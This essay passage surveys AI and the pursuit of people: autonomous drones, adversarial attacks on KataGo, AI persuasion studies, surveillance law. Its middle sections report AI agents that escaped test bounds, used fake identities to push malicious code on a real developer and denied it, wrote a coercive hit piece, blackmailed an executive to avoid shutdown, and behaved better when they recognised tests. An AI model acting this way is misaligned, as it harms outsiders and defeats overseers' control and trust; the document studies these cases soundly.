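A drone like this also looks for a type of target, such as a person with a rifle, rather than a particular person. People can therefore try to deceive it, for instance by hiding their weapons, but targeting by type also endangers others. The Lieber Institute worries that such a drone might mistake a farmer guarding his land for a fighter, or fail to recognise that someone is too badly hurt to fight. The Libyan case provides no evidence about the different task of following one named person through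 a crowd.

When people say that a drone hunted somebody, a human pilot often did the hunting. In the war in Ukraine, soldiers have flown small attack drones at individual people through a live video link. The pilot chooses the target, watches the person try to get away and adapts. In a partly automated attack, the pilot chooses the target and software keeps the drone on it for the last stretch. The machine does the whole job only if the software also chooses the target. These kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart from outside. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not somebody is steering it, so viewers can't tell from a video of a strike in Ukraine either.

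Automation removes one way of fighting back. In Libya, the government side neutralised the drones on Haftar's side by jamming them, but jamming the control link doesn't affect a drone that no longer needs it. Israel's Harpy, an older weapon, can defeat another kind of evasion. It homes in on radar signals, and crews often switch off their radar to hide. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for them to switch it back on.

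### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) outwitted one of these programs with another that loses to amateurs.

The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo over and over, and it could check how KataGo would respond to any position. This made KataGo the player whose rule is known in advance. The attacker only had to find something KataGo did badly, which didn't require becoming good at Go.

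The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, while behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture.

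KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead at possible continuations. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which should make it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of games. At 10 million positions, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

People could learn the ring attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against at least five other superhuman programs.

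KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, which used about half as much computing power as before, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It won 17.5% of a small sample of games when KataGo examined 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it against one new attacker after another, and built a program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker that could adapt. One defended program never lost to the original attacker but lost 92% of games to a retrained one that used a slight variation on the same trick. Retraining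 the attacker took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. In *Beyond the Board* (2024), an attacker beat a defended KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it searched 65,536. Wang and colleagues thought that enough training of this kind might eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit, and they acknowledged that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

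These results are encouraging for people who face a narrow system, because a program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could exploit. But somebody has to find the weakness first. The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, with no consequences if they lost. Mara can't practise against the system that is looking for her, and may get only one chance. She is more likely to benefit from a weakness that somebody else has found and published, which would help her only until the system's owner fixes it.

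A pursuer can also practise. The man's agent could test its recruiter message on thousands of simulated colleagues before writing to a real one. But the simulation might be wrong about the real colleague, and unlike the copy of KataGo, she can change how she responds partway through.

### AI against expert persuaders

That colleague may be the easiest route to Mara, because the agent doesn't have to outwit Mara herself. The largest test of AI systems against skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint since revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

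In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

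The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

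| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over all three experiments. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

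AI's lead seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing when their partner said something false.

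The chat software may have inflated this advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A human fraudster has neither restriction and can paste from a script.

The result suggests that slowing the conversation down would help someone like Mara's colleague, but it may not be enough, because the AI still argued about as well as the coached champions at human speed. She would be safer ending the conversation and ringing Mara.

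The experiments also didn't test people who were trying to resist. Of the participants who disagreed with the proposal, AI persuaded 48% to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. But they had agreed to the conversation, were paid for it and had nothing to lose by changing their minds, unlike someone asked to give away a friend's address.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This matters a lot to an election campaign, which needs people to stay convinced until they vote. It would not help Mara much, because her colleague needs to stay convinced only long enough to type an address.

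### Getting people to answer

There is much less evidence that AI persuades people outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 texted. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-made advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election and the advertising might have prevented a worse result.

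Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI's overall ability to influence people falls between an average person's and an average professional's. He gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to experiments, and notes that the charity experiment involved only fractions of a pound.

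He also describes a case closer to what the man's agent would do. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better at this than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a trauma counsellor. People there want to hear counterarguments, so the setting is still unusually favourable, but they weren't paid to take part.

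Mass campaigns may be a poor guide to the pursuit of one person, because the pursuer can use what he knows about her, though it isn't clear how much this adds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but in the other, which was larger, personalisation made little difference. Neither finding is much help in judging a message that mentions Mara's old town, because that message works by frightening her and she doesn't have to find it convincing.

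### Which advantages carry over

Scale is probably the advantage machines have in games that carries over best to pursuing real people. Suppose Mara has 30 former colleagues and each has a 5% chance of telling a convincing stranger where she is. An agent that writes to all of them has a 79% chance of finding out (1 − 0.95³⁰), even though almost everyone refuses. That figure holds only if the colleagues don't talk to each other. If the first person to become suspicious warns the rest, writing to all 30 makes the agent likely to be caught.

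Speed helps a pursuer a great deal in the open and in a live chat, but Mara can often remove that advantage by going indoors or leaving a message until tomorrow. Patience is harder to counter. Checking a climbing club's website every day for five years takes an agent almost no effort, whereas Mara has to stay careful the whole time. The evidence for this comes mostly from the logic of the search games and from weapons like the Harpy, since none of the experiments lasted long enough to test it on people.

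Either side can have the better information. The man's agent may have a lot of information about Mara, but in the Go games the weaker player could predict exactly how the stronger one would respond. If many people use the same agent, others will learn to recognise its habits, as they do with common scams.

The skill that programs gain from practising games is probably what carries over least well to pursuing people. A Go program can play millions of games with the same rules and a clear result at the end of each. An agent that writes to Mara's colleague and gets no reply can't tell whether the colleague is suspicious or on holiday. People also aren't limited to a fixed set of moves as Go players are, and can leave or call the police.

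A fair test would let people resist. Each volunteer could give a harmless code word to ten friends who had also agreed to take part, and a pursuer would have a month to get the word from any of them. The pursuers would be human professionals, a single agent working at human speed, and an agent with many copies and no speed limit. Half of the groups would know when the month began, and the other half would know only that it would be some time that year. Afterwards, all the groups would share what had given the pursuers away. They would then repeat the test for a second month with new code words, against some agents that had not changed and others that had learned from the first month.

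If only the agent with many copies beat the professionals, the danger would come mainly from speed and scale, and limiting how many messages an account can send would help a lot. If the groups that knew the date did no better than the others, being on guard would help very little. The second month would show whether people can find and exploit weaknesses in an agent, as the researchers did with KataGo, and whether those exploits still work once the agent has had a chance to learn.

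## Do AI systems go after people without being told to?

The man's agent and the persuasive chatbots targeted people because somebody had told them to. The permit agent did so without being told, but that example is invented. By late 2026 there were a few real cases to compare it with, and the best documented one happened during a British government test.

### The AISI test of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models to find out what harm they could do. It measures hacking ability by giving agents a simulated company network and asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran one such exercise 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs left the exercise and took action against real people and organisations.

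Most of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't measure how the models compare in general. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not established that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked under the same conditions. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

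A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17 actions. It first tried the permitted methods and failed. Then it noticed that a machine in the simulated network fetched software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and discuss changes to it. It looked for the people behind that software but found the wrong ones. One project's name happened to match a word from the exercise's theme, and another coincidence led the agent from there to a second developer. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

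The agent planned to get malicious code into one developer's project and wait for an update to carry it into the simulated network. It needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It researched both developers, confirmed that one of their email addresses was in use, and studied past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It then proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. Posing as a user of the software under a second invented identity, it wrote that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

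A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in a secure environment and warned everyone that it was malicious. The agent denied this. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake," claimed to have fixed them, and tried to add the malicious code again in a different form. It tried three versions, replacing each after someone caught it. Meanwhile, it sent the developers messages and files under false names and considered returning with a new identity. The maintainer never approved the change. The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and stopped only when it reached its text limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

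The agent did all five jobs of pursuit. It identified two people, found where it could reach them, predicted when one of them would be available, acted, and changed its approach each time it met resistance. The maintainer was in much the same position as Mara, since the agent needed an approval that the maintainer refused to give. The main difference is that this agent relied on deception, whereas the permit agent used threats.

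In other Mythos 5 runs, agents published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malicious software and tried to log in to a real developer's account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved setting up its attack on public internet services. AISI found no evidence that any of this harmed anyone, but it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. According to Scientific American, AISI considered the sequence with the maintainer the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person.

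### How much the set-up explains

AISI had made the incident possible. It gave the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything to reach the developers. It also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The public can't use either model without those filters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies, which fairly describes who was responsible.

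In some runs, faulty instructions also barred agents from part of the network that the intended solution required, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it had to break a rule or fail. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. The faulty instructions help explain why an agent would look for another way in, but AISI says some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

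Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, either. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The missing instruction is a weaker excuse than the faulty ones, because a human security tester would know not to invent a colleague to trick a stranger, even if the contract didn't mention strangers.

The hardest question is whether the agent believed it was dealing with real people. At one point it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI called the evidence mixed and said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent sincerely thought the maintainer was a character in a simulation, it acted without realising that it could harm a real person.

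This case was probably not a publicity stunt, although Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were meant to show how powerful the companies' models are. A government body ran the test and disclosed its own mistakes, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

### Two studies of the same attack

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations into why Mythos 5 did this. They used similar methods, but their results seem to conflict.

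Researchers can replay an agent's decisions because a language model works from text. They restore the record up to a chosen moment, where they can change a few sentences, and let the model continue many times. For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run in which the agent had pursued the maintainer. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays.

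The replays began partway through the worst of the 43 runs, after the agent had failed by permitted means. The 83% figure therefore mainly shows that the attack was not a rare outcome once the agent had reached that point. It doesn't measure the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody in any given hacking exercise.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic edited the record of the attack and replayed it. When the model's notes included a warning, before the attack, that its actions could harm real people, it attacked in only 13% of replays. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in just 2%, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum." After several steps, the model's notes on its progress made the plan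 look like one it had already checked.

In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated copies of the exercise, in which an attack could not reach anyone. When an agent's record grows too long, software condenses it into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether attacking would be harmful. Some versions of the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, these versions did not reduce the rate of attacks.

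| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The record of the real incident | Simulated copies of the exercise |
| Text the researchers changed | The model's own notes | A standard summary of its actions |
| What the new text said | The actions could harm real people | The target was real and not part of the test |
| Result | Attacks fell from 83% to 13% if the warning came first | No fall in attacks |

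The difference in wording may matter. AISI's text gave the model a fact about the target, but the model still often argued that the target was simulated. Anthropic's text stated the harm, which is the reason to stop, and put it among notes the model had supposedly written itself, which a model may be less inclined to dispute.

Timing may also matter. Anthropic's warning worked before the attack, while its evidence about real people had almost no effect afterwards. AISI's summary described what the agent had done so far, so a model reading it may already have been following the plan. In that case, AISI's result would resemble Anthropic's later one, and the two would conflict much less than they seem to. Researchers could check by inserting both texts at the same two points, before the attack and after it had begun.

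### Reasoning towards the answer it needed

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A copy working on the task may never consider that harm unless someone asks about it, so the finding doesn't necessarily show that the model knowingly does wrong. Anthropic's first result suggests that raising the question makes a large difference.

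AISI's explanation is motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue. AISI's best evidence is that Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that its targets were simulated but never gave bad arguments that they were real. An agent that was honestly confused would probably make some mistakes in each direction. In Anthropic's replays, the model claimed that the project's maintainers were part of the simulation while describing other users in the same conversation as real people.

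This makes the comparison with an actor less convincing, because an actor stops as soon as somebody shouts that the knife is real, while Mythos 5 tended to find a reason to think the situation wasn't real.

AISI says that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to determine what caused its actions, and that doing so would take further experiments and more information about its training. The study also covered only hacking exercises, so the same pattern might not appear in an agent applying for a permit.

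### Whether newer models improved or noticed the test

Anthropic ran the same replays with three other models: Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. They began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time and were much more likely to stop once they had started. AISI also found far less of this behaviour in newer Anthropic models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI says it can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised they were being tested.

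The improvement should carry over to ordinary work if training made the models care more about strangers, but it may not if they only learned to recognise tests. In that case, they would resemble the permit agent that leaves Mara alone because somebody is watching. The models could have recognised this test, since a record in which an agent is about to deceive a software developer looks very much like a test of whether it will.

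Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to attack, while the newer models may have treated it as a reason to be careful. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real, because the same claim may appear when it is false.

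Independent tests before release would help, but they require the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI examine Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Newer models do not behave better at every company. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newest model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Other language models simulated the computers and people involved, and AISI had again switched the filters off. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the scenarios and starting points differ. But they suggest that the problem was not limited to Mythos 5 and may not disappear as models get better.

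### Scott Shambaugh and the rejected code

The most personal case happened outside a test, in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor to be responsible for it.

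The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his own contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, and it speculated that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. Anthropic describes the article as a "personalized hit piece" intended to coerce him into changing his mind, but Shambaugh did not give in.

This is very close to what the permit agent did to Mara, but it happened on the open internet while an agent was doing a real job someone had given it, so a badly designed exercise can't explain the behavior.

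It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. Its operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it was published. But the operator had encouraged the agent to handle replies by itself, and its standing instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down. So even by the operator's account, someone had asked for a combative agent, though not for an attack on Shambaugh.

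The operator also had an obvious reason to play down their own part. Somebody could have suggested the article to the agent, or written it, and then blamed the software. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted by itself, but an outsider can't confirm this without complete records of what the operator typed. The case is good evidence that an agent can be used to carry out such an attack, but weaker evidence that it can start one without being told to.

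### Blackmail in an invented company

Before 2026, the best-known evidence came from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025 under the name "agentic misalignment." In the main scenario, a model handled email for an invented company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

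The researchers had built the scenario to produce this choice, putting the affair where the model would find it and closing off most of the gentler ways to avoid the shutdown. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail anyone at a real company. But they show that a model could identify a person as an obstacle and his secret as useful without anyone suggesting it.

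When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to do such things, the blackmail became much less common but did not stop. In another variation, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. Recognising a test was therefore associated with better behavior in that model, and AISI suspects the same may be true of the newer ones. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief changed the behavior, because the model could have stated whichever belief fit what it was already going to do.

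Those models are now old. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran new simulations on models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself. It was looking for serious misbehavior under controlled conditions, so the results can show what agents are capable of, but not how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked an organisation, and nobody has reported that they singled out a person there. The breach began during OpenAI's hacking evaluations, which ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says its models communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, got onto the internet and entered other companies' systems. It attributes most of this to a very capable research model that it used only internally.

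The agents at AISI had permission to use the internet, but OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. OpenAI's agents had to get past that barrier before they could attack anyone, so careless test design explains less of what happened there than at AISI.

### A desire to harm, or too little reason not to

Suppose an agent weighs up an attack on somebody as follows. Attacking improves its chance of completing the task by g. The agent thinks there is a probability p that the target is a real person, and it gives harm to a real person a weight of w. It attacks if

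g > p × w

With g at 0.2 and w at 1, the agent attacks only if p, its estimate of the chance that the person is real, is below 20%. A mistaken agent has a normal w but sets p too low. An indifferent agent has a w close to zero, so p hardly affects its decision. An agent that wants to hurt people has a negative w and would attack even when that didn't help with the task.

| | If the agent learns that the target is real | If attacking can't help with the task |
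|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It attacks less | It doesn't attack |
| Indifference | It attacks as often | It doesn't attack |
| A desire to harm | It attacks as often, or more | It still attacks |

A desire to harm is the least plausible of the three explanations. Mythos 5 approached the maintainer only after failing to get the data in other ways, and everything it did to the maintainer was part of its plan to get it. AISI and Anthropic both concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. MJ Rathbun's article looks the most like spite, because insulting someone is unlikely to get code accepted, but that agent's instructions and the many angry articles in its training data could explain it.

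AISI's results are hard to explain as an honest mistake, because telling the model that the target was real didn't reduce the attacks. Complete indifference to harm doesn't explain Anthropic's results well either, since an agent that gave no weight to harm wouldn't attack so much less after reading a note about it.

The formula assumes that the agent estimates p first and then decides, which may be the wrong order. If AISI is right about motivated reasoning, the decision partly came first, and the attack's usefulness lowered Mythos 5's estimate of the chance that anyone real was involved. Mythos 5 would then have had some concern for other people, but this would have affected its choice only when something drew its attention to the harm early enough. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. People often fail in a similar way, though the cause may be different.

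Test design sets the value of g, so it is compatible with these explanations. The faulty instructions blocked the permitted route, which made attacking a stranger more useful, and the open internet made the attack possible. Better design would have protected the maintainer without giving the agent a stronger reason to leave the maintainer alone. Mara's town can't write its planning rules to ensure that she never gets in an agent's way.

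The absence of malice is some comfort for Mara, because an agent that is only trying to get the permit should leave her alone once she no longer handles the application. Until then, it may be hard to deter. The maintainer refused repeatedly and received another version of the code each time.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could run the experiment in the table's second column in simulation. They would leave the developers within the agent's reach but make it clear that the developers' software had no connection to the target network. If the agent still pursued the developers, it would either have attacking people as a goal in itself or be repeating a habit from its training. If it stopped, it had been attacking them as a way to reach the network.

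Another experiment could give the agent a quick way to find out who is real, such as a supervisor who answers within a minute. An agent that was really unsure and would act on the answer would ask before writing to anyone, while one using doubt as an excuse would avoid asking, or would ask and then explain the answer away.

To measure the effect of the set-up, AISI could repeat the exercise on a simulated internet, where attacks would be harmless. Half of the runs would have correct instructions and half would have an explicit rule against contacting outsiders, so that a quarter had both. If the instructions and the rule together eliminated nearly all the attacks, poor design would be mostly to blame. Attacks that continued despite both would be much more worrying than anything in the original 122.

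Resolving the dispute over newer models will require tests that are harder for them to recognise as tests. Researchers could build pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look, and see whether a model treats people worse in the more realistic one. They could also try to find and suppress the internal activity associated with treating a scenario as a test. If Opus 5.5 still left the maintainer alone, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

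None of these experiments shows how often agents go after people in ordinary work. AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but rare events are easy to miss. If one job in 10,000 led an agent to pursue somebody, a million jobs would produce about 100 cases, but checking 1,000 of those jobs at random would give only about a 10% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). By the time of its first report, AISI had scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar conduct. An AI company could scan its customers' jobs in the same way, if it kept the records and the customers agreed, and count how often an agent looked up, deceived or pressured someone nobody had mentioned.

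## Which safeguards work against which threat?

The company that runs an AI agent is best placed to restrain it. If the company scanned its customers' jobs, it might catch an agent that was pressuring Mara. The scan wouldn't stop an immigration officer from looking up her address. Only the law can restrain him, because his employer gave him the app and he may be using it legally.

### European limits on face recognition

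Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, concern tracking tools. Both have applied since February 2025. One forbids building or enlarging a face-recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The other forbids the police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other physical features, for example by checking live camera footage against a watchlist.

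The ban on live identification has three exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

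The Act sets looser rules for searches of recorded footage. It doesn't cover military or national security uses, so it wouldn't apply to a system like Lavender. The ban on live identification applies only to police, so it doesn't bind the man looking for Mara. The ban on scraping protects her better because it keeps people from building a database he could search.

Since August 2025, companies that break these bans have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities impose the fines, but many governments missed the deadline for naming those authorities. Companies outside Europe may also deny that its laws apply to them. Clearview AI, which has no office in Europe, did so after the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 under Europe's older data protection law.

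### When American police need a warrant

In the United States, the main limit on police tracking is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which usually requires the government to get a judge's warrant before a search. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to records of a phone's location over short periods. The case began when a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied an hour of locations without names, then two hours for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three people, including Okello Chatrie.

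The government argued that obtaining such a short record didn't count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to give Google the data. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres about every two minutes, and the Court reasoned that people share such data only as a by-product of using their phones. It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case was good enough (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*).

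Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, conclude that police now need a warrant for any tracking by phone. They are less sure about plate readers, drones and face recognition at protests. The Court distinguished a 1983 ruling that let police follow a car with a radio beeper, because that surveillance was confined to public roads. Plate readers also watch public roads, so the 1983 ruling may still apply to them. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it would be illogical to protect a woman's location inside a clinic but not the record of her walking in. They also note that Google now keeps phone location data on users' own phones, so it has none to give police.

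The ruling leaves a larger gap because, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, the courts have not decided whether an agency may buy location data that it would need a warrant to demand. KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate in March that the bureau buys commercial data, and declined to promise not to buy Americans' locations. An officer who needs a judge's approval to get Mara's location data from a phone company may therefore be able to buy it from a broker without that approval.

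Campaigners hoped Congress would close this gap when it renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to the nearly 350,000 people they target each year. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes how supporters failed in April to secure a warrant requirement for searching those messages. A weaker House bill would have required written reasons for each search and up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. It failed in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

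In June the House failed to pass another extension of Section 702 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. By November some senior Democrats wanted to use the annual defence bill to renew the law before the new Congress met, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms first, told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them.

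It is also hard to know how much data the government buys. The intelligence agencies published their first report on the subject in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose its purchases too. Disclosure would help lawmakers more than it would help Mara. Even a warrant requirement would protect her only from the government, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private buyers. A ban on selling the data would protect her from both the officer and the man.

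### Proving that a feed manipulates people

Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans manipulation, but a regulator has to prove that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

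The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. But it is arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers a recommender that learned a technique nobody chose, as the ones trained on simulated users did.

Harm is hard to prove even with good data. Suppose 5% of people on a ranked feed develop a serious sleep problem, compared with 4% of similar people on a chronological one. If the ranked feed prevented no cases, it caused about a fifth of those among its users:

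(5 − 4) / 5 = 20%

No single user could show that the feed probably caused her problem, but among a million users it would have harmed about 10,000. Article 5 refers to harm to groups, so a regulator could rely on that total. The regulator would still have to show that manipulation caused the harm, rather than something else such as endless scrolling, and only the platform can easily test that.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, doesn't depend on proving manipulation. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, and to give approved researchers access to data. The feed option helps people who choose it early. It may help less if they switch later, since turning off X's algorithm in the 2023 experiment didn't reverse its political effect.

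### The weapons talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Armies that use them must still follow the ordinary laws of war (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). These laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that these rules are hard to follow when the person who activates a weapon may not know whom, when or where it will strike.

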